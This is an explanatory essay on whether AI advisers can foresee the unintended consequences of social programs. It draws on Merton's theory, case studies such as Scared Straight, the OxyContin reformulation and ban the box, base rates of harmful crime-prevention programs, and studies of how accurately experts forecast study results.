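# Can AI advisers foresee the unintended consequences of social interventions?

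## What unintended consequences are and why people fail to foresee them

An unintended consequence of a social intervention is an effect that was not one of its aims. A social intervention is any program, law or rule meant to change how people live or behave, such as a job-training scheme or a ban on plastic bags. Planners often fail to foresee unintended consequences. They can now ask an AI adviser, meaning a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict what an intervention will do. Whether the model can predict the effects that planners miss depends partly on why planners miss them, which sociologists have studied since the 1930s.

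Toronto fitted nearly every signalled intersection with a display that counts down the seconds until the light changes, so that pedestrians could judge whether they had time to cross. In *Full transparency is not always a good thing*, Kapoor and Magesan (2014) estimated that the displays reduced the number of pedestrians hit by cars but raised monthly collisions between cars by about 5%. They attribute the increase to drivers, who could also see the displays, speeding up to beat the light. Rear-end crashes increased, and the effect grew as drivers got used to the displays. If the displays had merely distracted drivers, the increase should have been largest at the start. An effect like this, which arises because people adapt to the intervention, is called a second-order effect.

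### Benefits, side harms and backfires

Some unintended consequences are welcome. West Germany began requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets in 1976, but riders who ignored the rule faced no fine until August 1980. Motorcycle thefts then began to fall, and by 1986 the rate per registered motorcycle was less than 40% of its 1980 level. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) attributes the fall to opportunist thieves rarely having a helmet with them and being conspicuous without one. The paper found little sign that thieves had switched to other vehicles. There were roughly 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts a year, while car thefts rose by only 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell, though a change in insurance rules may explain part of the fall in bicycle thefts.

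A side harm is an unwanted effect that comes with the wanted one. Chicago Booth describes research finding that California's local bans on disposable shopping bags cut the use of those bags by 40 million pounds a year, but that shoppers bought almost 12 million pounds more trash bags. The bans still reduced plastic use overall, though by much less than 40 million pounds.

A backfire is a result opposite to the aim. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* (Oxman, Chesire and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "paradoxical" effect and distinguishes it from side effects. A reading program backfires if it makes children worse at reading, but if it improves their reading and makes them less creative, the lost creativity is a side effect. The same result can count as either, depending on how someone words the aim. Toronto's extra car crashes are a side effect if the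 displays were meant to protect pedestrians, and a backfire if they were meant to improve road safety in general.

None of these labels depends on whether anyone expected the effect. An unanticipated consequence is one that the people who chose the intervention did not expect. Every unanticipated consequence is unintended, since nobody can aim at a result they do not expect, but many unintended consequences are anticipated. For example, a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects it to make the patient feel sick but does not intend that effect.

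The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials in charge of China's one-child policy knew rural couples might abandon or even kill infant daughters, and that they barred scholars from studying the subject. By 2010 the country recorded 118 male births for every 100 female ones. Writers often describe this shortage of girls as something the planners failed to foresee, but those officials would have learned nothing new from a better forecast. Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The phrase lends itself to this use because it makes a choice sound like an accident.

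### Merton's causes

The standard account of why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton counts an effect as a consequence only if it would not have happened without the action, and he points out that unforeseen effects need not be bad. Summaries of the article often list five causes of this failure. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists six by separating complexity from ignorance, which helps in deciding which failures more knowledge could prevent.

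Ignorance is the most obvious reason people fail to foresee consequences. People act before they know enough, often because they have to. Merton adds that it would be foolish to wait for complete knowledge, because finding things out takes time and energy that people need for other purposes, and an economy can't work if everyone is a social engineer.

Complexity produces what Merton calls chance consequences, which depend on so many small circumstances that nobody could predict them, even with a sound understanding of the general patterns. Merton cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré's point that tiny differences at the start can produce enormous ones at the end. A forecaster may be able to give the range of possible results but not say which one will happen.

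People can err in reading the present situation, predicting the future, choosing an action or carrying it out. Merton singles out the assumption that an action that produced the desired result before will do so again. The successful action becomes a habit, and people stop checking whether conditions have changed. They may also focus on one part of a problem and neglect the rest, sometimes because it is too distressing to think about.

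Another reason is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which somebody wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. The action may be a rational way to get that result but irrational given everything else the person cares about.

Basic values can equally keep people from considering further consequences, because people act on the belief that the action itself is right. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic, as the sociologist Max Weber described it. Believers worked hard and lived frugally out of duty, which made them rich, and their wealth gradually made them less austere.

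The last cause is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the behaviour it describes. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses would sink into deeper misery. Socialist preaching of that idea helped workers organise and bargain for better terms, and to that extent the forecast held back the misery it predicted. By contrast, as Merton observed in a later essay, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

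### Two warnings on method, and what researchers do about them

Merton also warned of two difficulties in studying such effects. One is working out how much an action contributed to what followed. He asked, for example, how far Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was to blame for the spread of organised crime.

Toronto's countdown displays, which were meant to protect pedestrians, raise the same difficulty. In *The impact of pedestrian countdown signals on pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions*, Richmond, Willan and colleagues reanalysed records of 9,262 collisions at 1,965 of the city's intersections. They found that vehicles hit pedestrians 26% more often after the displays went in, with a margin of error from 11% to 42%. Kapoor and Magesan had found that vehicles hit pedestrians less often.

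The findings depend heavily on what each study compared. Richmond and colleagues compared the periods before and after installation, adjusting statistically for season and for trends over time. Kapoor and Magesan used the gradual rollout to compare intersections that had displays with those still waiting for them, and argued that labour costs, not accident records, set the order of installation. If they are right about that, their design better controls for other changes in the city, but it does not settle the dispute. The evidence about pedestrians in Toronto remains less certain than short accounts suggest.

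A comparison group can reverse the reading of a result, making an intervention that looked harmless look harmful. *Interventions to reduce pedestrian road traffic injuries*, a systematic review, includes a 2017 study by Rothman in which pedestrian crashes fell by 1% at intersections that got countdown signals and by 22% at the comparison sites.

A randomised trial deals with attribution by drawing lots. Researchers assign people, schools or districts by chance either to receive the intervention or to go without it. If the groups are large enough, they are alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure, so a later gap between them that is too big to be luck must come from the intervention. That gap is the treatment effect. To compare effects on different scales, researchers often express it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual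 results spread around their average:

effect in SD = (average with the intervention − average without it) ÷ SD of the outcome

Suppose reading scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points and a tutoring scheme raises the average by 3. The effect is 0.2 SD, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. If the scheme instead lowered the average by 3 points, the effect would be −0.2 SD and the scheme would have backfired.

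Trials can miss unintended consequences. The UK government's *Magenta Book*, its official guidance on evaluation, warns of spillovers, which are effects on neighbouring areas outside the program, and of displacement, in which one place gains and another loses. If extra patrols drive burglars out of the treated streets and into the comparison streets, the patrols will appear to work even though the town has as many burglaries as before. Trials also miss any harms that the researchers did not choose to measure.

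Merton also warned that people who get a result they did not want can claim afterwards that they wanted it all along, like the thrown horseman who declared that he was "simply dismounting". He thought the danger smaller with organisations, which usually have to state their goals. Researchers now make a similar commitment through pre-registration, publishing their questions, design and planned analysis before they collect or analyse any outcome data. They may still change the plan, but they have to document and explain the change. The UK government recommends pre-registration because it stops researchers from "fishing" through the data for a flattering result. The published plan also helps to show which effects were intended.

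A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Training adjusts its billions of internal numbers until, given the start of a passage, it assigns high probability to the words that come next. Further training shapes it to answer questions usefully. The training text comes from books, websites, scientific articles and many other sources, and includes little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anyone who tests a model on past interventions has to check this date, because a correct answer about a trial published before it may only reproduce the published result.

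### Which causes could a better-informed adviser remove?

Wide reading is the obvious remedy for ignorance, and the helmet case suggests it might help a great deal. When West Germany introduced its fines, the effect on theft was already in print. Motorcycle thefts in London fell by 24% in the year after helmets became compulsory in June 1973, and a British government study briefly mentioned the drop in 1976. Dutch survey figures showed a similar pattern. An official in Bonn was unlikely to find a remark in a British report on another subject. A model trained on millions of documents offers a better chance of finding it, and it answers in minutes, which also eases Merton's problem of the time and effort needed to find out.

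A model can draw only on what people have written down. Oxman and colleagues cite a review of 35 study reports on teaching laypeople to think critically about health choices. Only one of those reports assessed a possible adverse effect. When researchers haven't looked for harm, it is easy to mistake the absence of reported harm for evidence of safety.

Widely discussed issues can also crowd out local facts. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The allocations tracked public debate, which focuses much more on housing and youth unemployment than on pensions and healthcare, and they understated the differences between the two countries. The models were highly consistent, which a user might take for reliability, but they showed little sensitivity to the country in question.

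Chance consequences leave less room for improvement. Reading can narrow the range of likely outcomes, but it cannot supply local details that nobody recorded, and those details can determine whether an intervention helps or harms. In Kapoor and Magesan's analysis, the Toronto displays had their largest effects at intersections that had been safe, and may have reduced collisions at the most dangerous ones. A useful forecast for another city would therefore need the accident history of each of its intersections.

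The evidence on whether AI advisers can reduce error is mixed. A well-read adviser can list the places where a familiar measure failed. This helps because both novel interventions and tested ones used in a new setting can cause harm, as Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions*. But models also make the error that Merton singled out, which is to expect the past to continue. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked some 30 models for low, middle and high estimates of what came next in series of numbers that had been climbing ever faster. In simulated epidemics, where a public-health measure later cut transmission, the models that do better on general tests made worse forecasts. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 (on a scale from −1 to +1). It was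 +0.61 for series that rose in a straight line before a similar crash. The stronger models' high estimates followed the accelerating curve upward and were far above the outcome once the trend broke.

Knowing the history helped only sometimes. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a Covid-19 outbreak, the stronger models again forecast better than the weaker ones. For past hyperinflations, such labels made no difference, although the models identified the crisis correctly in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but the forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high. The researchers had picked the Covid-19 and hyperinflation series, along with a set of American house prices, because the trend broke,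 which made the pattern more likely to appear. But it also appeared, more weakly, across 1,339 measles seasons in American states that they had not picked that way. These are forecasts of number series, not of policies, and stronger models have come out since. Still, an official who renews last year's program despite knowing that conditions have changed is making much the same mistake.

An adviser cannot remove the problem of immediate interest, because it lies with the person asking. A minister who needs a visible success before an election may not ask about side effects, or may ask and then ignore the answer. The OECD's *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* attributes governments' neglect of such evaluations partly to political barriers, and a forecast is easier to ignore than a finished trial. An adviser can still put a warning in writing,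 so that an official who goes ahead can no longer claim the harm was unanticipated.

Commitment to basic values is not obviously a defect to remove. Someone who supports a ban because they think the conduct is wrong is not making a mistake about the ban's consequences, and may still support it after learning what they are. A forecast can quantify the harm that would come from acting on the principle, but whether to accept that harm is a separate decision.

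Public prediction is the one cause that a better adviser could make worse, because the more people trust a forecast, the more of them will act on it. Suppose a city forecasts what share of drivers will take a new bridge at rush hour, and drivers try to avoid the crowd. If the city announces 70%, 30% take the bridge, and if it announces 30%, 70% do. Only a forecast of 50% comes true. So a forecast can still be accurate after it is published, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react, and records of that are scarce.

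A forecast of harm can turn out wrong because officials acted on it. Suppose an adviser warns a ministry that a new benefit rule will push tenants out of their homes, and the ministry rewrites the rule. The tenants stay, and the forecast looks wrong. Anyone who later checks the adviser's record needs to know which warnings led officials to change course, or they will count some of the adviser's most useful predictions as mistakes.

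## Programs and policies that did harm, and how common they are

Some social interventions have done harm. Researchers have usually discovered this by comparing people who received the intervention with similar people who did not. Four well-known cases differ in how strong the evidence is and in whether anyone had reason to expect the result. These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often harm occurs. To find that out, researchers have to count the harmful results across a whole class of programs, including the successful ones.

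### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, believed that a steady adult friend could keep a boy from becoming a criminal, and he designed the first randomised trial in criminology to find out. In the late 1930s his staff recruited 650 boys from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. As Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) describe in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics and sorted them into matched pairs. With a few exceptions, a coin toss decided which boy in each pair joined the program.

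From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent many of them to summer camp and advised their parents. The other boys received no special services. In 1942 the staff had to cut the sample to 506 boys because of wartime shortages.

Two early follow-ups found no clear effect on crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that 96 of the treated boys and 92 of the controls had appeared in court by 1948. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, thirty years after the program ended, and found signs of harm.

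*Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports McCord's figures. Courts had convicted equal numbers of men in the two groups, but among those with a criminal record, 78% of the treated men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the controls. In each group, 9.5% of the men had died, but the treated men had died six years earlier on average. In questionnaires, 29% of treated men and 43% of controls reported white-collar or professional jobs. Yet two-thirds of the treated men who replied said the program had helped them.

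McCord compared the groups on many other measures, such as life satisfaction and political views, and found no difference. Comparing two groups on dozens of measures will produce a few differences by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation here because the differences all favoured the same group, but the cut of 1942 may also have contributed. Gottfredson reports that the staff looked only at the treated boys and dropped those who seemed to have few needs. Each dropped boy's matched partner left the study too, however well or badly he was doing. The treated group therefore lost its more promising members, while the control group lost a mixture. After the cut, the controls had a small advantage on 19 of 20 background measures.

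McCord offered several explanations for the harm. The boys might have absorbed values that clashed with those at home, come to depend on help that then stopped, or learned to see themselves as people who needed help. The program might also have raised expectations that their adult lives did not meet. She found some support only for this last explanation, because treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

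She later favoured peer contagion, also called deviancy training, as the explanation: young people encourage one another's misbehaviour by admiring it. Boys who went to summer camp more than once were more likely than their matched controls to turn out badly, by a ratio of ten to one, while a single stay made no difference. But counsellors chose who went to camp, and they may have picked boys who were already getting into trouble. Nobody recorded how the boys behaved with one another at camp.

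By the end of 2017, 446 of the 506 men had died. Welsh and colleagues found that the median age at death was 69 for treated men and 70 for controls. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before the age of 40. None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could readily have produced them, and the researchers concluded that the earlier harm to mortality had not persisted. But treated men may still have fared worse. The best estimate was that they died at an 18% higher rate than controls, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher. The follow-up did not cover crime in later life.

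An adviser in 1939 had no earlier trial to consult. The first evaluators noticed a problem before McCord did. Helen Witmer, who helped write the 1951 report, thought the program had harmed many of the most troubled boys, and warned against giving such work to relatively untrained staff. McCord's data did not support the idea that the most troubled boys did worst.

### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began meeting groups of teenagers to frighten them away from crime. The men's accounts of prison life often included exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, and more than 30 jurisdictions copied the program (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing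 Juvenile Delinquency*). The film had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

Petrosino and colleagues found nine American trials of prison visits for young people, with 946 participants in total, assigned to groups at random or by alternation. None showed a clear reduction in offending. In New Jersey, 41% of the young people who visited a prison committed new offences, compared with 11% of the controls. In California, police arrested 81% of the visitors and 67% of the controls. In Virginia, the two groups had almost the same results after six months.

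Seven of the trials reported what share of each group reoffended. The reviewers pooled them and estimated that a visit multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7. The low end of the margin of error was roughly 1.1 or 1.2 and the high end 2.4 or 2.6, depending on the statistical method. Odds are the number who offend divided by the number who do not, so if 30 in every 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, about 42 would do so after a visit, or 1.4 times as many.

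The New Jersey trial, which had the most extreme result, also had the most serious flaw, because three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers did not follow the random assignment. Without that trial, the multiplier falls to 1.47, and the margin of error only just excludes no effect. *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (2021), a later analysis of 13 studies with 1,536 participants, found an overall effect of 0.10 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It combined offending with related outcomes, so it does not directly contradict the earlier review. Prison visits do not appear to prevent crime, and the trials that measured reoffending suggest that the visits increase it.

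Why they would do so is unclear. James Finckenauer, who ran the New Jersey trial, thought that teenagers might have taken the intimidation as a challenge to prove they were not scared, or come to see the prisoners as romantic figures. If he was right, harsher sessions should do more damage. But one of the largest effects came from a Michigan trial in which boys toured a reformatory, and the report mentioned no presentation by inmates. None of the trials collected the data needed to test his explanation.

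The Michigan trial also gave an early warning, but hardly anyone noticed it. The state's Department of Corrections ran the trial in 1967, twelve years before the documentary, and found that 43% of the boys who took the tour reoffended, compared with 17% of those who did not. The department described the experiment in a very short internal report and gave the result little attention. That report would not have been in the training data of a language model trained on everything in print by 1978.

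Later warnings were easier to find, and officials still ignored them. In 1979, evaluators of a prison tour program in Illinois advised against continuing or expanding it. In 2003, the state's governor signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for students at risk of crime. The evaluators had also surveyed participants, parents and teachers, who unanimously supported the program. As in Cambridge and Somerville, participants' praise was no evidence that the program had worked, and an adviser that learns from written accounts will come across a lot of such praise.

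### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that many Americans misused by crushing the tablets and snorting or injecting the drug. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged companies to develop opioids of this kind.

The whole country switched at once, so researchers had no untouched group for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compares states by how common OxyContin misuse was before the change. Any effect of the new tablets should have been largest where misuse was highest. Heroin deaths rose sharply in those states immediately after the switch. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the national increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the reformulation,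 and they found less evidence that it reduced opioid deaths overall. A research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes a separate analysis in which heroin deaths replaced deaths from other opioids one for one.

This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Another event around 2010, such as the police campaign against clinics in Florida that sold painkillers to almost anyone, could have hit the same states hardest. But the timing fits the reformulation well.

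People who could no longer misuse the tablets turned to a drug that was cheap, available and more dangerous. Drug-policy experts see this so often that they call it the "balloon" effect, according to an article by the American Economic Association, because squeezing the problem in one place makes it bulge in another. An adviser who knew that literature could easily have predicted that some users would switch. It would have been much harder to predict whether the change would save lives, because that depended on how many people would switch rather than stop, how much deadlier the substitute was, and how many people would never start misusing opioids because the tablets had become less attractive.

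Abby Alpert, a co-author, raised that last possibility as a reason to expect long-run benefits. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), by Powell and Pacula, covered a longer period and found the opposite. States more exposed to the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl, a still more potent opioid, as illegal markets grew and adapted.

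### Ban the box

Many American job applications used to have a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" rules forbid employers from asking about this until later in the hiring process. Their main aim is to help people with records find work. Many supporters also hoped to narrow racial gaps in employment, since a larger share of Black men than white men have records.

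*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018) tested how racial gaps in callbacks changed after New Jersey and New York City barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent employers there about 15,000 online applications from invented young men, before and after the rules took effect. Each applicant had a typically Black or typically white name, and whether he had a conviction was chosen at random. Among employers who had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. The question had also put people with records at a disadvantage, since employers who asked it were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one.

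Economists call the likely mechanism statistical discrimination. An employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records, but can no longer see who has one, guesses from the applicant's race. Black applicants without records then lose the chance to show that when they first apply.

The evidence on employment is less clear than the evidence on callbacks. In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen used a monthly government survey to compare places that adopted the rules at different times. They estimated that the rules cut employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the list of which places had adopted the rules and when. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, they report that the estimate stayed about the same in the original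 survey. But they found no clear effect in a second government survey with a much larger sample, which should have been able to detect a job loss as large as the first survey suggested.

Other studies measured whether the rules achieved their main aim, and their results also conflict. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that employment rose by up to 4% among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods. Evan Rose found that a Seattle law had almost no effect on the employment or earnings of people with criminal records. The increase in discrimination at the callback stage is the firmest finding because it comes from an experiment, though the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in two places.

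In 2006, well before New Jersey and New York City acted in 2015, Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll reported that employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire Black workers than employers who did not. They suggested that some employers who did not check records used race as a substitute. Like the early evidence on helmets and motorcycle theft, this warning came from a study of a different question.

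### Theory failure, implementation failure and peer contagion

Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, collected harmful results from evaluations of crime-prevention programs and looked for causes. They suspect that some of the programs did harm because the basic idea was wrong, which is called theory failure. Scared Straight is their clearest example, because staff delivered the prison visits as planned and the results were still bad. They think theory failure may also apply to boot camps, which put offenders through military drill and hard exercise without a developed theory of why that would stop them offending. But in some studies of juvenile boot camps, the control group received drug counselling and schooling while the boot-camp group exercised, so boot camp may have looked harmful partly because the alternative was better than usual.

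Implementation failure means that people carried out a sound idea badly. Welsh and Rocque think it explains the harmful results from some drug courts, which offer supervised treatment to offenders with drug problems. Drug courts reduce reoffending by 12% on average, so the idea seems to work. But they settled on implementation failure largely by ruling out other explanations, and the original reports contained little detail on how the courts had operated.

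Gottfredson reports more direct evidence from Project PATHE in Charleston, South Carolina, which randomly assigned 1,161 struggling students to receive counselling and tutoring or to go without. Among twelfth graders, 76% of the treated students graduated, compared with 42% of the controls. But the treated students reported more drug involvement overall, and in one school their drug use was 0.52 standard deviations higher than the controls'. In exit interviews, the program's staff at that school could not state the principles they were meant to follow. Their poor grasp of the program may explain the higher drug use there, but researchers looked for that explanation only after seeing the result. A difference in one of seven schools could also be due to chance.

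*Cures That Harm* (McCord, 2003) gives examples of crime-prevention programs that had bad effects on some participants even though they were well designed and well run.

Evidence from other programs supports McCord's later explanation, peer contagion. *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects Associated With Aggregating High-Risk Adolescents* (Poulin, Dishion and Burraston, 2001) reports on a trial that brought high-risk teenagers together in groups to teach them better behaviour. Over three years, the groups contributed to increases in smoking and teacher-reported delinquency. Teenagers who had started with low levels of delinquency were especially affected. Gottfredson's team observed after-school programs and found that students encouraged one another's misbehaviour more during loosely structured activities. More adult supervision did not counteract this.

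Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, doubt that contagion in treatment groups does much damage, because teenagers spend far more time with their friends outside the sessions and any influence inside them should be small by comparison. Welsh and Rocque's data do not settle the question. All four harmful programs for juveniles that they could classify worked with groups, but so do many successful ones. Ten of the 15 harmful programs for adults also used groups, but the theory of peer contagion is about adolescents.

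A forecaster could spot some of these causes more easily than others. A written plan may reveal a weak theory, or show that troubled teenagers will spend hours together with little to do, but it will rarely show that the staff in one school will misunderstand the program.

### The base rate for crime prevention

Welsh and Rocque estimated the base rate of harm, meaning how often programs do harm, from 15 systematic reviews published by the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that gathers evidence on social programs. The reviews covered 574 studies with 645 separate results, of which 232 (36%) were beneficial, 391 (61%) showed no clear effect and 22 (3.4%) were harmful. Each harmful result came from a different study, so about one study in 26 (3.8%) had a harmful result.

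Welsh and Rocque counted a result as harmful if people in the program did worse than a comparison group on a measure of crime or delinquency and the difference was statistically significant. If a study had followed people up more than once, they used the latest result. They included only programs aimed at individuals, not at places such as housing estates or city centres. The rate of harmful results varied widely by type of program.

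| Type of program | Studies | Studies with a harmful result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 2 | 28.6% |
| Follow-up visits after domestic violence calls | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Boot camps | 32 | 5 | 15.6% |
| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 10 | 1 | 10.0% |
| Custodial compared with non-custodial sentences | 23 | 2 | 8.7% |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 4 | 7.3% |
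| Drug courts | 154 | 5 | 3.2% |
| Anti-bullying programs | 53 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Seven other types, including mentoring and parent training | 230 | 0 | 0% |

The zeros can mislead when the number of studies is small. Mentoring had no harmful results in 20 studies, but if one mentoring program in ten did harm, a set of 20 studies would still show no harm about one time in eight. The count omits the Cambridge-Somerville program, which resembled mentoring, because none of the 15 reviews included it.

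The true rate of harm could be higher than 3.4%, partly because the count covers only crime. A program that kept teenagers out of court but made them drop out of school would count as a success. The count also omits harm to people outside the program, including crime that moves to a neighbouring area. It would have missed both the heroin deaths after 2010 and the racial gap in callbacks. Evaluators in this field also commonly stop after six or twelve months, but the signs of harm in the Cambridge-Somerville study appeared only after thirty years.

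Small studies also miss harm. Only two of the seven Scared Straight trials count as harmful in the table, though the pooled results suggest that prison visits do harm in general. The other five trials also leaned toward harm, but none was large enough to rule out chance.

Harmful results are probably also undercounted because reviewers miss unreleased evaluations. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and government reports that no journal had published. Welsh and Rocque could count these because the Campbell reviewers search for such documents, but the reviewers cannot find an evaluation that an agency kept to itself.

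The true rate may also be lower, because some of the harmful results could be due to chance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Half of those chance results fall on the harmful side, so about 2.5% of programs that do nothing will appear to do harm. If every program behind the 413 results that were not beneficial had in fact done nothing, chance would still have produced about ten harmful results, nearly half of the 22.

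Chance explains the harmful results better for drug courts than for boot camps. It should produce about one harmful result in 32 boot-camp studies, but there were five. If drug courts had no effect, it should produce about four in 154 studies, and there were five. The harmful drug-court results may therefore be due to chance rather than to the poor management that Welsh and Rocque suppose.

Only three of the 22 harmful results came from randomised experiments. In the other studies, the people who entered the program may already have been more likely to reoffend than those who did not. Welsh and Rocque also warn against calling a program harmful because of one bad result. They obtained the original reports of 20 of the 22 studies, and ten of those included positive or neutral effects on other outcomes.

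Given these corrections, 3% to 4% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an evaluation will find that a crime-prevention program aimed at individuals raised crime. All but two of the harmful programs were American. The chance that an intervention will have some unwanted effect on someone is higher.

### Counts from other fields

Comparable figures from other fields are scarce. Welsh and Rocque mention a 2002 review that found 17 alcohol and drug abuse prevention programs with harmful effects, often alongside good ones, but calculating a rate of harm would also require the number of programs that did no harm.

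In medicine, Jeremy Howick and colleagues examined 1,567 treatments in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence* (2022) and found statistically significant evidence of harm for 127, or 8.1%. But the Cochrane reviews had measured harms for only 577 of the treatments, and the share among those was 22%. The gap between the two figures shows how much a rate of harm depends on whether anyone looked for it. Neither figure is comparable with the crime-prevention rate, which counts only backfires, because most people would call these medical harms side effects.

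In education, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis reviewed 141 large randomised trials in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019). The average effect was a gain of 0.06 SD, and the margin of error around a typical result spanned 0.30 SD. A trial that imprecise would usually find no clear effect from a program that lowered scores by 0.1 SD. A count of statistically significant harms in education would therefore tend to be low even if modest harm were fairly common. International development has no well-established figure for how often programs do harm, so a forecaster there has to borrow a rate from another field or count the results of similar programs.

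### Hirschman's objection

People predict backfires far more often than evaluators find them. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform, from attacks on the French Revolution to criticism of universal suffrage and the welfare state. He found that opponents kept claiming a reform would do the opposite of what it aimed at (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something that earlier reforms had won (jeopardy). Critics of England's Poor Laws, for example, argued that relief for the poor created more poverty. Hirschman accepted that some reforms do backfire, but he objected to how readily people make the claim, since anyone can say that a reform will do the opposite of what it promises without knowing much about it.

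The crime-prevention figures largely support him on perversity. A prediction that every program would increase crime would have been correct for one study in 26, and beneficial results outnumbered harmful ones by more than ten to one. The futility argument fits the figures much better, because 61% of results showed no clear effect, although some of those studies were probably too small to detect one.

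The same figures also show that some warnings were more than rhetoric. Harmful results appeared in about one in six boot-camp studies and two of the seven Scared Straight trials, so critics of those programs had a stronger case than the overall rate implies. The figures have little bearing on the reforms Hirschman wrote about, because researchers cannot randomly assign universal suffrage, and a program for a few hundred offenders is a poor guide to a change in the whole welfare system.

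The stock argument appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model can produce a version of it for any proposal. A warning that would fit every reform equally well is no reason to depart from the base rate. For ban the box, the 2006 study of employers who check criminal records was a reason to depart from it, because the study concerned the information that the rules would hide.

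## How well human experts predict what interventions do

An official who wants to know what a program will do can already ask experts or assume that it will have no effect. An AI adviser is useful if it predicts better than both. Researchers have measured experts' accuracy by asking them to predict the results of studies not yet published.

### Forecasts of 100 research projects

The most comprehensive set of such predictions comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite others to forecast its results. Recent topics include cash grants to very small businesses in Iraq and exempting food from value-added tax in Papua New Guinea. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects that researchers posted from 2020 to 2024. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people took part. They made 53,298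 forecasts, and results are available for 66 of the projects.

On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments. Vivalt advises policymakers and funders who collect such forecasts to cut the predicted effects by about half. One of the platform's surveys covered a trial that paid low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, raising their household income by about 40%. Many experts expected the money to make a bigger difference than it did. Vivalt reports that recipients' well-being improved in the first year but after that was no different from a comparison group's.

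Still, the treatments that forecasters expected to have larger effects generally did, so an official could use the average forecast to choose between programs even if it overstated each program's effect.

Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but specialists in a study's field did no better than other academics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also found almost no difference in accuracy between specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups greatly underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The specialists' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

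Forecasters' track records predicted their accuracy better than their fields did. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others. A paid panel of regular forecasters also did well, but other repeat forecasters did not, so practice alone does not seem to explain the panel's success.

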